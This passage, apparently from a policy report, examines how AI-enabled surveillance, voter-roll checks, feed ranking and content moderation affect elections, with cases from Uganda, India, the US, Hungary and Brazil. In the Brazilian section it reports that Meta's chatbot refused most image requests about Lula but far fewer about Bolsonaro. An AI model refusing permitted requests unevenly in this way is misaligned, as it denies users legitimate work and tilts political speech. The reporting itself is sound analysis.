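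Gaps in the surveillance system may matter less in Myanmar than they would elsewhere. When the punishment for opposition can be death, even a small chance of being identified is a grave risk. According to the United Nations, military air strikes killed at least 170 people during the election period.

President Yoweri Museveni, in power since 1986, ran again in Uganda's latest election, in January 2026. The Irish Times' *Chinese surveillance systems appear across Ugandan capital Kampala* quotes a police spokesman confirming that Huawei was supplying cameras with facial recognition and AI across the country. The project cost $126 million. Its 1,800 cameras in Kampala feed a national police command centre, according to The Observer (Uganda)'s *Uganda President in the CCTV control room*.

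The evidence of political use dates from the previous election campaign. In November 2020, Ugandan police said camera footage had helped them trace some of the hundreds of people they arrested after protests over the detention of Bobi Wine, the main opposition candidate. Facial recognition may well have helped, but officers can also recognise people in footage themselves.

The best-known allegation involves hacking, not facial recognition. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei employees had helped Ugandan officials break into Wine's encrypted communications, after which police swarmed a concert and arrested him and dozens of supporters. Huawei denied the allegation, according to Reuters' *Uganda's cash-strapped cops spend $126 million on CCTV from Huawei*. If the allegation is true, it is a serious case of spying on an opponent.

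Before Uganda's 2026 vote, the evidence consisted largely of fears and warnings. Biometric Update's *Fresh concerns over impact of Uganda's expanding digital surveillance* describes the suspected surveillance of one person and a report by Unwanted Witness, a digital rights group, on spying in seven African countries. These are good reasons to investigate, but they don't show that police used AI to identify opponents in that campaign. Ugandans can't easily find out whether police did, and people deciding whether to attend a rally may reasonably assume that police will use AI to identify them.

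### Spending by eleven African governments

Uganda is one of 11 countries in a March 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, and the African Digital Rights Network. According to the study, as reported in IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026), these countries spent at least $2 billion on surveillance technology, mostly Chinese systems that recognise faces and number plates. Nigeria spent over $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million. The real total is certainly higher, because the researchers found no figures for two countries and incomplete ones for the other nine.

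The totals are a poor measure of how closely each government can watch its citizens. Mauritius, with about 1.3 million people, spent roughly $350 per person, while Nigeria, with well over 200 million, spent about $2. The prices also include control rooms and years of maintenance. According to the study, as quoted by ADF Magazine, a typical purchase was between 2,000 and 5,000 cameras.

Camera locations would be better evidence of political intent. IPS reports the study's finding that Mozambique's government placed smart cameras where the political opposition is concentrated. For Zimbabwe, it reports only that government critics fear the technology is targeting them. Later articles make broader claims. Bencherif, in *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship*, says the study's mapping shows cameras clustered where opposition parties organise rather than where crime is highest. African Arguments'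 *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* says much the same but adds central business districts. City centres have protests, but they also have banks and theft, so police would probably put cameras there whatever they thought of the opposition. To show political targeting, researchers would need to compare neighbourhoods with similar crime and traffic but different voting records.

The governments say the cameras prevent crime and terrorism, but the researchers found no compelling evidence that they had reduced either. Governments that keep their spending secret are unlikely to publish good data on the results, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove that the cameras are ineffective. Still, citizens are accepting a political risk for a benefit nobody has demonstrated. According to ADF Magazine, the study also found that none of the 11 countries gives people an adequate way to seek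 redress for surveillance errors.

Kenya was the study's third-largest spender, yet its cameras did not prevent young Kenyans from organising mass protests in 2024 and 2025. African Arguments cites an Amnesty International report that linked the crackdown to at least 128 deaths and more than 3,000 arrests. There is statistical evidence that facial recognition reduces unrest in China, but Kenya's police have fewer resources than China's, and Kenyans were angry enough to march anyway.

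### Checking American voters with SAVE

Officials can also keep opponents from voting by challenging their registration. In the United States, the main tool for checking citizenship is SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), a Department of Homeland Security service originally built to check whether immigrants qualify for public benefits. In 2025 the department connected it to Social Security records and let states upload voter lists in bulk. SAVE mostly matches records, so it is closer to ordinary automation than to machine learning.

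The justification is that only citizens may vote in federal elections and that states must enforce that rule. By early 2026, officials had run nearly 50 million registrations through SAVE, and the department had referred about 10,000 of them, or 0.02%, for investigation. Texas announced in October 2025 that SAVE had flagged 2,724 possible noncitizens among more than 18 million registered voters. But Travis County, which includes Austin, found that about a quarter of the 97 people flagged there had already shown proof of citizenship when they registered.

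This kind of error is hard to avoid when violations are rare. Suppose a state has 10 million registered voters, of whom 1,000 are not citizens. A check catches 900 of them and wrongly flags only one citizen in 20,000. Even this low error rate produces 500 wrong flags, so 36% of the 1,400 people flagged are lawful voters.

Naturalised citizens are at much greater risk of being wrongly flagged than people born in the country, because Social Security records can be out of date for people who became citizens after receiving their number. This skew is unintended, at least at first, and it would favour whichever party naturalised citizens support less. Too few people have been flagged so far to decide anything but a very close race.

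A flag does not by itself remove a voter from the roll. In Texas, the county writes to the voter, who has 30 days to prove citizenship. An eligible voter who has moved or mistakes the letter for a scam can still lose their registration. The federal data belongs to a department under the president, and in many states the chief election official is an elected politician from one of the parties. Both may have an interest in who stays on the roll.

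### India's special intensive revision

India has revised its rolls on a far larger scale. In June 2025 the Election Commission ordered a "special intensive revision" in Bihar, a poor state due to vote that November. Every registered voter had to submit a form, and many also had to provide documents. The commission said that migration, unreported deaths and the registration of illegal immigrants had made the old roll unreliable. Some of this was true, since the last such revision in Bihar had been more than 20 years earlier.

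Bihar's roll fell from 78.9 million names to 72.4 million in the August draft. The commission said that about 2.2 million of those removed had died, 3.6 million had moved or could not be found, and 0.7 million were registered more than once. The final roll had 74.2 million names. The increase of 1.8 million includes new voters as well as people who successfully challenged their removal, so it does not measure error in the draft. The commission published no error rate, but campaigners brought living people to the Supreme Court whom officials had recorded as dead.

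In Bihar, local officials did most of the work by going from house to house, but software played a larger part when the commission extended the revision to 12 more states and territories. In West Bengal, it flagged about 12.5 million voters for "logical discrepancies" between their details and an older roll. It could flag a voter because a parent's name did not match, or because the recorded age gap between parent and child was implausibly small. These simple rules need no machine learning. They can catch fraudulent entries, but also spelling mistakes and badly recorded birthdays, which are common in old Indian records.

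These flags far outnumbered SAVE's. If 5% of them had led to the removal of an eligible voter, about 625,000 people would have lost their vote in one state. The actual share depends on how carefully officials checked each case and whether poor or migrant voters could produce documents in time. The 130 million removals that the Delhi protesters called illegal include dead voters and duplicate entries, so that total isn't a count of errors either.

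India's Election Commission controls the voter roll, the software and the first decision on each case. The commission is not a candidate, but the government has a say in choosing its members, so the opposition has reason to want proof that the removals are fair. In August 2025, the Supreme Court ordered the commission to publish the names missing from Bihar's draft roll, with a reason for each. In January 2026, the court also ordered it to display the names of the flagged voters in West Bengal. Parties and journalists can use such lists to check at voters' homes whether people recorded as dead are alive.

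## Whether biased enforcement keeps incumbents in power

Removing posts, watching rallies and striking names from a voter roll can be unfair without changing who governs. These practices keep an incumbent in power only if they shift enough votes, and they keep the incumbent there for long only if each victory helps secure the next. Nobody seems to have measured how many votes AI-enabled enforcement has shifted in a national election. The available evidence is indirect. It comes from research on protests and social media feeds, and from elections that powerful incumbents lost.

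### Entrenchment, popularity and incumbency

*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) defines entrenchment as making political change more difficult than it otherwise would or should be. A party can stay in office for a long time without being entrenched if voters keep re-electing it because they still like it, just as the law against murder lasts because people still support it.

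Judging whether change is too difficult requires a comparison. Lawyers often ask whether a present majority that wants a new government can get one, or whether the incumbent is harder to remove now than the previous office holder was. Under the second comparison, an unpopular incumbent who beat a similarly advantaged predecessor is not entrenched. Ordinary incumbency advantages, such as name recognition and news coverage, don't count as entrenchment either, because they mostly pass to whoever wins.

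A party can entrench itself without changing election law, although that is how parties usually do it. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republican legislature sharply restricted public-sector unions, which mostly supported Democrats, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. Levinson and Sachs call this functional entrenchment and point out that courts largely ignore it. A biased classifier would work similarly, because changing its threshold doesn't change any election rule.

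Their definition takes voters' preferences as given, however those preferences arose, which is an awkward limit for this subject. Striking a voter off the roll would count as entrenchment, but hiding a true corruption story that would have changed the voter's mind would not. They accept that a broader definition is possible, and one seems necessary here because much AI-enabled enforcement affects what voters see. But ordinary campaigning also changes minds, so the broader definition should cover only cases in which the enforcer uses a power over its rivals' speech that the rivals don't have over the enforcer's.

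### A model of five elections

Suppose two parties contest five elections. The margin between them varies around zero along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two results in three fall within 5 points of a tie. If biased enforcement gives one party an advantage of *a* points, its chance of winning is

Φ(*a* ÷ 5),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations above its centre.

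| The party's advantage | Chance of winning each election | Chance of winning all five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3% |
| 2 points every time | 66% | 12% |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, then 10 points | 66%, 79%, 88%, 95%, 98% | 42% |

The party can gain a 2-point advantage by getting just one voter in 100 to switch sides, or by keeping about 4% of the other party's supporters at home. If the advantage stays at 2 points, the party will probably still lose at least once in five elections. If the advantage grows, the early elections matter most. The party has a 48% chance of losing one of the first two, but if it wins both, it has an 82% chance of winning the remaining three.

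These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. In the model, the party has its advantage from the start, but most parties have to win office before they control enforcement. If the first election is even and the advantage then grows from 2 to 8 points, the chance of five wins falls from 42% to 22%. If opinion is instead more volatile, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the chance falls from 42% to 18%.

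The model also treats each election as independent of the others. Real parties stay popular or unpopular for years, so one would win five elections in a row more than 3% of the time even without any bias. A party that is 2 points more popular than its rival would also win all five 12% of the time. A run of victories therefore can't show whether an incumbent is entrenched or well liked.

Several things could break the loop. A recession might swing opinion 10 points against the incumbent, which would make even the fifth election a toss-up. Opposition parties might unite, a court might take the tool away, or voters might move to a platform the incumbent doesn't control. The incumbent might also win without gaining more control, and its advantage would then stop growing.

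An advantage could also grow in jumps. *Democratic Resilience and Sociotechnical Shocks* (Rahimian and Colaresi, 2025) models the harassment of American election officials. Each official quits when the harassment exceeds a personal limit, and those who remain then share the same total among fewer people. If the limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, harassment that starts at 0.20 per official drives out about 28% of them, and the losses stop there. A starting level above 0.25 eventually drives out everyone, and an incumbent could then fill the posts with loyalists. This is a theoretical result, not a finding about any real election office, but it suggests that better pay or more support would raise officials' limits, and with them the level of harassment needed to drive everyone out.

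### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI helps a government stay in control comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines records of local unrest, police purchases of facial recognition software, and the sellers' new software registrations and export deals. The unrest data came from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports.

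One study found that police bought more facial recognition software after unrest, with most of the increase coming in the following quarter. The same places also bought more high-resolution cameras. Police agencies that had acquired more of the software later hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs.

Police buy the software where they expect trouble, so places with more of it might have more unrest even if it worked well. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which makes unrest more or less likely but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. They compared how much unrest the same kind of weather produced in prefectures (administrative areas below the province) with different amounts of police AI. Weather that favoured unrest had a smaller effect where police had previously bought more. AI bought by other parts of the government made no such difference,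 which suggests that the police software was responsible, not some general feature of richer or more modern places.

The purchases also helped the firms. Beraja and colleagues looked at each firm's first police contract in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Within two years, the firm had produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Some were for ordinary commercial customers. The firm's likelihood of starting to export tripled, and firms without contracts did not seem to suffer. Unrest therefore leads to purchases that help firms produce more software, which the police can then buy.

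Beraja and colleagues don't conclude that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. In a later study of international trade, the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. These purchases coincided with declines in the quality of the buyers' institutions. This correlation doesn't show that the purchases caused the declines, because a government that is already becoming more repressive has more reason to buy surveillance tools.

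Findings about unrest in China are weak evidence about competitive elections, because China's national leaders don't face one and its police can punish protesters with little interference from courts or opposition parties. Cameras can identify people at a protest, but the secret ballot prevents cameras outside a polling station from recording how anyone votes. Moscow's Sfera system can keep people away from a rally without changing their opinion of the mayor. Surveillance could still affect an election by making it harder for the opposition to recruit, raise money or show how much support it has, but *AI-tocracy* doesn't measure those effects.

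Evidence from a wider range of countries is much less clear. *A Comparative Study of Online Disinformation and Offline Protests* (Ruohonen, 2021) analysed protests of at least 50 people against the state in 125 countries from 2000 to 2019. Countries whose governments were more able to shut down the internet had fewer protests, with about 16% fewer for a one-unit increase (roughly one standard deviation) in the measure of that ability.

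In Ruohonen's study, more social media monitoring was associated with more protests. The abstract gives the opposite direction, but according to the conclusion, higher scores on the monitoring scale mean less surveillance. Monitoring may provoke protests, or governments may monitor more when they expect them. The study doesn't use an outside factor, such as the weather, to separate these explanations. It also covers monitoring of every kind, most of which probably involved little AI.

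### Feed ranking and political attitudes

A platform can influence voters without removing posts, by changing the order in which it shows them. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarises a seven-week experiment on X that randomly assigned active users to the platform's ranked feed or a chronological one. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more active and moved towards conservative political positions, but those who switched the other way didn't move back.

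The ranked feed favoured conservative content, and favoured political activists over traditional news outlets. Some users began following conservative activists while using it and kept following them after switching to the chronological feed, which helps explain why the effect lasted. Switching feeds in either direction did not change people's partisanship or hostility towards the other side.

This may also help explain why earlier experiments found so little effect. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) recounts experiments on Facebook and Instagram, published in 2023, in which showing people fewer posts from politically like-minded sources did not make their attitudes less polarised. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) notes that a temporary change to a feed doesn't undo the network of accounts that the algorithm helped a person build. Even a chronological feed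 contains posts that other people found through the algorithm and shared.

That paper also describes an experiment on X in which researchers, without the company's help, moved posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or partisan hostility up or down the feed. The published effect was about two points on a 100-point scale of warmth towards the opposing party. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a browser extension to test five new ranking algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit, four of them designed to reduce polarisation. These experiments are useful for anyone who wants a calmer feed, but an enforcer with a stake in the result would care more about votes, and polarisation can fall without either party gaining votes.

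Even a small effect on votes could matter in a close election. Suppose a third of voters use a platform, and its ranking persuades one in 100 of them to switch sides. The margin would move by about two-thirds of a point. In the five-election model, this would raise the favoured party's chance in an even contest from 50% to about 55%. The X experiment makes such a shift plausible, but it measured political opinions, and people often change their minds about an issue without changing their vote. The bias may also help a challenger. Lula said Meta's bias helped his challenger in Brazil, though Lula still won.

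### Hungary's April 2026 election

Control of the state does not reliably keep incumbents in power. Viktor Orbán lost Hungary's April 2026 election after his party, Fidesz, and its small Christian Democratic ally had won four in a row, usually with two-thirds of the seats. Fidesz had used those majorities to rewrite the constitution, redraw constituencies and choose the people who ran the courts, the media regulator and the audit office.

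The Hungarian campaign was badly unequal. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026), from the election observers of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, found that the government and Fidesz together received about 65% of the news airtime on M1, the main public channel. The opposition party TISZA received 29%, most of it negative. The government used the personal data of people who had registered for state programmes to send them messages that echoed those of Fidesz. Parliament had abolished the limit on campaign spending in June 2025. When parties complained to the election commission, the members chosen by Fidesz and its ally regularly voted as a bloc.

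Fidesz used AI too, though mainly for propaganda. Its official Facebook account posted an AI-generated video in which a girl asks for her father, who is then executed, apparently in Ukraine. Orbán's account posted a fake phone call between TISZA's leader, Péter Magyar, and the president of the European Commission. Both videos were labeled as AI-generated. TikTok also removed a network of 107 fake accounts based in Hungary that attacked TISZA, and a second network of 45 accounts based in Ukraine that attacked politicians including Orbán.

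TISZA won 53.2% of the list vote to Fidesz's 38.6%, on a record turnout of nearly 80%, and Orbán conceded that night. Hispán's (2026) report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary*, attributes the government's weakness to high inflation, falling living standards, poor public services and a scandal over a pardon. Several opposition parties had also stood aside for TISZA, which gave voters a single strong challenger.

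Under the five-election model, this result was almost impossible. If Fidesz had a 10-point advantage when it sought a fifth straight win, its underlying deficit must have been nearly 25 points, or five standard deviations. Either its advantage was much smaller than that, or opinion can move much further than the model allows, and probably both are true. Fidesz may still have lost by less than it would have in a fair contest, and the same advantage might have been enough to win a closer one.

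Fidesz also did not control Facebook, the country's most popular platform, and the Hungarian regulator could not punish the largest platforms under EU law. Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026) explains that Fidesz had previously dominated social media through political advertising, which Meta and Google stopped selling in the EU before the campaign. Fidesz politicians then posted twice as much as TISZA's candidates, but TISZA's reach was two to three times greater. Fact-checkers still found 181 advertisements from Fidesz candidates in less than a month, of which Facebook had taken down 19. Hungary is therefore a good test of whether biased broadcasters and referees are enough to keep a party in power, but a poorer test of what happens when the government can also order posts removed within three hours.

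Some of the system Fidesz built ended up helping its opponents. The electoral rules give the largest party extra seats, and this time they turned TISZA's 53% of the vote into 71% of the seats. Many of Orbán's laws need a two-thirds majority to change, and the seven elected members of the election commission have terms that run until September 2031. If TISZA had won narrowly, it would have governed alongside officials and laws it could not remove, and Fidesz would have kept some of its power after losing office.

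Magyar's government ended the state of emergency in May and limited prime ministers to eight years in office in June. It is less clear whether it will change the electoral rules that now favour it. If entrenchment is judged by comparing a governing party with its predecessors, TISZA would not be entrenched even if it kept every advantage Fidesz had, because it beat a party with those same advantages. That test seems too lenient, which is a good reason to ask instead whether a majority could remove TISZA.

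Incumbents outside Hungary have also lost despite large advantages. Malaysia's ruling coalition, in power since independence, redrew constituencies and passed a law against "fake news" shortly before the 2018 election, but lost. Zambia's government restricted WhatsApp and Facebook on election day in 2021, and the president lost by a wide margin. Poland's ruling party had the state broadcaster on its side in 2023, but lost its majority. These cases don't show how often such advantages fail, because one could list many more incumbents who controlled the state and won.

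### Backlash and evasion

Enforcement can also make an incumbent less popular. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed police to ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended them, who could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500). By most estimates, more than 100,000 people marched in Budapest that June, far more than in any previous year, and police later said they would not punish them. Many seem to have come because of the ban, and the threat of identification did not deter them, perhaps because few believed the police would fine a crowd of that size.

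Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms in September 2025 because they had not registered with it. Young people who were already angry about corruption protested, and police killed 19 people on the first day of large demonstrations. The government lifted the ban that night, and the prime minister resigned the next day. The killings probably contributed more to his resignation than the ban did, but the ban helped start the protests.

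People can also get around enforcement. When China suddenly blocked Instagram during the Hong Kong protests of 2014, millions of users acquired software to bypass the block, according to the political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts. Many then joined other banned sites, such as Facebook and Twitter, so the block exposed people to political material they had not previously looked for. In Hungary, Magyar got around hostile broadcasters mostly by travelling. *Breaking the Spell* (2026), by an organization that supports campaigns against authoritarian governments, counts over 2,500 local TISZA groups and visits to more than 700 towns and villages. The organization judges that Orbán's AI material failed to persuade voters, but it does not measure the effect.

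These examples all involve enforcement that people noticed. People know when their government has blocked Facebook, but they may never learn that a classifier has demoted a post, and they can't get angry about a story they never saw. So the known cases probably exaggerate how often enforcement backfires. They also suggest that an enforcer with a stake in the result would do better with small, hidden changes than with a ban, and machine learning makes such changes easier. But small changes may move too few votes to matter.

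### Older methods

Incumbents kept themselves in power long before AI. Levinson and Sachs observe that a dictator can imprison or shoot opponents instead of taking away their votes. In Hungary, Malaysia, Zambia and Poland, by contrast, the main challengers were able to run, and officials counted enough of the votes honestly for them to win. Observers in Hungary rated voting positively at 99% of the polling stations they visited.

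Incumbents who stay in power often restrict the opposition more directly. Before its election, Myanmar's military had imprisoned Aung San Suu Kyi and dissolved her party, which had won the previous election by a landslide. Russian officials kept the anti-war party Yabloko off the ballot in 2026. Uganda's government shut down the internet two days before the January vote while holding one of President Museveni's best-known opponents in jail on treason charges, and Museveni won. None of these measures requires machine learning, and any one of them could easily outweigh a 2-point advantage from biased moderation.

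The timing also suggests that AI did not create these incumbents' advantages. Museveni had been in power for more than three decades before Huawei's cameras arrived in Kampala, and Vladimir Putin had ruled Russia for about two decades before Moscow's metro adopted facial recognition. AI might still help such rulers stay in power by making arrests quicker or reducing the number of police they need. Researchers could test this by adapting the method Beraja and colleagues used to study unrest, comparing turnout and opposition support in similar districts before and after the cameras arrived. This would work only where officials still counted the votes honestly.

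## Electoral commissions and electoral courts

Orbán lost in Hungary partly because election officials counted the votes honestly. Electoral bodies can also act before the vote, for example by ordering a platform to treat two candidates equally or by warning a candidate about a fake video. But a body with the power to restrain a platform could also use it to favor one side in a campaign, so it matters a great deal who controls that body.

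Countries organise this work differently. A ministry runs Denmark's elections, India and Britain have separate commissions, and Brazil gives the job to a court.

### Six parts of independence

An electoral body can be independent in some respects and dependent in others, so it helps to check its appointments, tenure and budget separately. Appointment is the most visible of these, and covers who picks the members and whether one party can do it alone. Tenure covers how long members serve, who can dismiss them, and whether they need anyone's goodwill to be reappointed. The budget matters because a government that controls it can block an investigation it dislikes by refusing to pay the investigators.

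AI-enabled enforcement makes three other things more important for an electoral commission or court. The institution needs enough technical skill to judge whether a company's account of its own software is plausible. It needs access to system logs, which record what the software did, to whom and when. It also needs the power to compel a platform to hand over those logs, change a setting or restore a post.

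An electoral body's strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. Judges with secure jobs and the power to impose large fines still have to rely on a company's own account if they can't read its logs. The worst case is probably a body that can compel anything and whose members owe their seats to the governing party, because that party can then use it against a platform or an opponent.

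| | Brazil's Superior Electoral Court | India's Election Commission | UK Electoral Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Higher courts choose five judges; the president picks two lawyers from a Supreme Court list | The prime minister, a minister he picks and the opposition leader | The House of Commons, through a committee chaired by the Speaker |
| Tenure | Two years, renewable once | Six years or until age 65, with no reappointment | Fixed terms |
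| Budget | Part of the judiciary's budget | Agreed with the finance ministry | Reviewed by the Speaker's committee |
| Technical skill | No expert examination in fast-track cases | Runs its own voter-roll software | Has piloted AI detection |
| Access to logs | What a platform files in court | Its own voter-roll records | Posts on social media, not platforms' logs |
| Power to compel | Binding orders and daily fines | Directs officials and can order posts removed | Can refer posts to platforms or police |

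### Research on whether independence helps

The evidence that independent electoral bodies improve elections is weaker than one might expect, given how often international advisers recommend them. Sarah Birch's *Electoral Institutions and Popular Confidence in Electoral Processes* (2008) compared what voters in new and established democracies thought of their elections. Proportional voting systems and public funding for parties were associated with higher confidence, but formal independence of the electoral body was associated with lower confidence.

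Distrust of elections is probably a reason countries set up independent commissions, not a result of the commissions' independence. Countries with a history of rigged elections probably create them because people don't trust a ministry to run the vote, while countries with a trusted civil service see less need for them. In Denmark, a ministry oversees elections, and experts regularly rate them among the cleanest in the world.

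Carolien van Ham and Staffan Lindberg (2015) argue in *When Guardians Matter Most* that the design of an electoral body affects the quality of elections most where other institutions are weak. In a country with honest civil servants, active courts and a free press, somebody will probably expose an incumbent who pressures the electoral body, but elsewhere that body may be the only obstacle to the incumbent.

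Later work separates formal independence, which the law promises, from actual independence, which is whether officials can defy the government in practice. In *Building Impartial Electoral Management?* (2019), van Ham and Holly Ann Garnett measured several parts of formal independence separately instead of sorting electoral bodies into two or three types. They found more support for formal independence than earlier studies had. In *Getting Away with Foul Play?* (2017), Birch and van Ham found that an active and independent judiciary, press or civil society can partly compensate when an electoral body lacks actual independence.

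Researchers usually measure a commission's actual independence by asking experts on each country, and an expert may call a commission independent because its last election went well. That would produce a correlation between independence and good elections even if independence did not improve elections. No one seems to have tested whether an electoral body's technical skill or access to logs improves elections. Few electoral bodies have had either for long, so the evidence on both comes from individual cases.

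### Lula's complaint against Meta

The most informative case so far is Brazil, where the Superior Electoral Court (TSE in Portuguese) runs national elections, writes detailed campaign rules and tries people accused of breaking them. Lula trailed Flávio Bolsonaro, a senator and the son of former president Jair Bolsonaro, in the first round of the October 2026 presidential election, and the two went to a runoff on 25 October.

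On 10 October, Lula's campaign complained to the court that Meta was favouring Bolsonaro through biased algorithms and AI restrictions. According to Wallace, the evidence included comments about Bolsonaro in which Meta's automatic translation had changed "future prisoner" to "future president". The campaign also said that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts. The newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were more restricted than Bolsonaro's.

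Here a private company controlled the enforcement tools, and an incumbent president seeking re-election asked a court to restrain it. The usual worry is about office holders who control enforcement themselves. The president's complaint could still be right, but a company that faces daily fines, and that he may regulate for another four years, has good reason to overcorrect in his favour.

A single judge, Marco Aurélio Bellizze, granted part of the request on 15 October (Abrão, *TSE exige tratamento igualitário a Lula e Flávio nas redes da Meta*, 2026). He ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally and threatened it with a fine of 500,000 reais (about $90,000) a day. The full court unanimously upheld his order the next day (PB Agora, *TSE decide manter ordem para Meta garantir isonomia a candidatos*, 2026).

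The court's official summary of the case, TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), lists 17 orders. Meta could not reduce the reach of political posts about either candidate except where the law allowed, and it could exclude only the campaigns' official profiles, not their supporters, from its recommendations. To repair damage, it had to lift the restrictions it had wrongly placed on Lula's advertising account, deliver promotion his campaign had bought but not received, and finish investigating 255 profiles that the campaign called fake. A person had to review restrictions on either campaign's advertising account, and Meta AI, the company's chatbot, had to apply the same standard to both candidates.

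Meta overran its deadlines. On 19 October, Bellizze gave it 24 hours to prove equal treatment, according to Oliveira (2026), in *Ministro do TSE dá 24 horas para a Meta comprovar isonomia*. In response, Meta listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. Bolsonaro's campaign then joined the case and said Meta had treated it unfairly too.

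The electoral prosecutors told the court that Meta had met only some of its obligations and suggested a fine without naming an amount, according to PB Agora's *MP Eleitoral aponta que Meta não cumpriu todas as determinações do TSE* (2026). They also argued that the errors undermined Meta's explanation because they varied by candidate. Unintended skew can also produce this variation, however, which weakens their argument.

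Lula won the runoff with 51.8% of the valid votes, a lead of more than 4.4 million, so Meta's software didn't make him lose the election. It is much harder to say whether the software narrowed his lead or whether the court's orders widened it.

### The ruling of 10 November

Sixteen days after the runoff, the court's seven judges voted unanimously to fine Meta 7.5 million reais, or about $1.3 million. ABC News' *Brazil fines Facebook $1.3M for failing to comply with court orders* (2026) breaks the total down into three days at 500,000 reais per day and six days at 1 million per day.

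They found that Meta had fully complied with four groups of orders, including those on Lula's advertising account and undelivered promotion. It had complied late with three others, including the investigation of the 255 profiles, and only partly with most of the rest. For instance, about a fifth of the entries in its report on suspended advertisements were incomplete. Meta had also failed to report within 48 hours on what it was doing, and the court did not accept a consolidated report submitted after the runoff as a substitute.

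According to Meta's own figures, reported by Macia (2026) in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas*, Meta AI refused 24.7% of requests for images supporting Bolsonaro and 98.1% of those relating to Lula before Meta corrected the tool. An auditor could detect a gap that wide from a few dozen requests. However, the requests may have differed in kind, and the gap could have an innocent cause. For example, a filter meant to block fake pictures of sitting presidents would refuse far more requests about Lula than about his challenger. Bellizze accepted that Meta had tried to narrow the gap, but did not accept that it had proved identical treatment.

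He also declined to find that Meta had meant to help Bolsonaro, because that would need strong evidence of intent, which this kind of case could not produce. Under Brazilian law, complaints about campaign propaganda follow a fast procedure that excludes expert examination and complex technical evidence, so the judges checked compliance by reading documents, many of them Meta's own. Some were in English, and some gave only combined totals. On the central complaint, that Meta was reducing the reach of Lula's side, the company offered mainly general assurances of equal treatment.

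Meta had a reasonable objection to the outside studies that suggested bias. Richter (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições*, reports Meta's claim that the studies ignored differences between the campaigns' digital strategies and repeated views of the same video. Either factor could make one candidate's reach look larger without any bias. Lula's lawyer, Angelo Longo Ferraro, replied that Meta called everything an error but never explained why the errors hurt only one side. Detailed delivery records could help show who is right, but the court kept the technical documents on the algorithms secret. Lula's campaign may see most of the other documents, but some only at the court's registry and without taking copies.

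Richter writes that the court will continue to investigate whether Meta favoured a candidate, with no date for a final decision. The court upheld this complaint in part, and the official summary suggests instead that the ruling closed it, leaving the question of intent to another procedure. Federal prosecutors filed a separate civil suit against Meta on 21 October, after opening an inquiry into account takedowns.

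The $1.3 million fine was too small to deter Meta, whose revenue last year was $201 billion, or about $1.3 million every three and a half minutes. The threat of losing access to the country may be a stronger deterrent, since Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X nationwide for more than a month in 2024 after X defied court orders.

The court acted quickly where it could, issuing its first order within five days of the complaint and ten days before the vote, and Meta reversed some restrictions in time to matter. But the court had no way to look inside the system during the campaign. An independent technician with access to delivery records for those ten days might have helped both candidates more than the fine did.

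### Making, applying and judging the same rules

The court wrote the rule at the centre of the Meta case. Article 9-D of a TSE resolution, which the court issued under electoral law, gives platforms a duty of care towards the integrity of elections. The court then decided whether Meta had complied and imposed the fine. Critics of the court think this gives one institution too much power, and part of their objection resembles Coke's principle that no one should be a judge in their own cause.

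Brazil's 1997 elections law lets the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) issue instructions for carrying out the law, but not restrict rights or create new penalties. How far the court respects that limit is open to argument. Lawyers disputed whether a fine in the law's section on anonymous online campaigning could also apply to disinformation, and the TSE decided that it covers abusive speech more broadly, according to slides by TRE-MT, the regional electoral court of Mato Grosso. In October 2022, ten days before a presidential runoff, the TSE also gave its president the power to order the removal of posts that repeated material it had already ruled false, without opening a new case for each one.

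Appeals are a partial check at best. Constitutional appeals go to the Supreme Court, where three of the eleven judges also sit on the electoral court. Those three may hear such an appeal even if they took part in the original decision.

Jair Bolsonaro's supporters have their own reasons to distrust the court. After he lost in 2022, it fined his party 22.9 million reais, about three times the fine on Meta, for asking it to throw out the votes from older voting machines. The party had no good evidence for its request and challenged only the runoff, although voters had used the same machines in the first round. Still, a party that has paid such a fine is unlikely to see the court as neutral.

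The court's defenders can answer that somebody has to regulate platforms during elections, and that Congress has debated a general law for years without passing one. The elections law requires the court to hold a public hearing and issue its instructions by 5 March of an election year, well before the official campaign. Judges serve two-year terms, renewable once, so nobody controls the court for long. The Meta fine was based on ordinary civil procedure, which lets Brazilian courts fine people who disobey their orders, and not on a rule the court had invented.

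The court's membership is the best answer to the charge of partisanship in this case. Jair Bolsonaro appointed its president, Kassio Nunes Marques, and another member, André Mendonça, to the Supreme Court. Nunes Marques has also been willing to oppose the electoral court. Brasil de Fato reported in 2022 that he had used his Supreme Court seat to suspend two of the electoral court's rulings, one of them against a politician who had alleged fraud in the voting machines. A Supreme Court panel reversed him in that case within days. Yet Nunes Marques and Mendonça both voted to fine Meta on the complaint of the president who had just beaten Bolsonaro's son.

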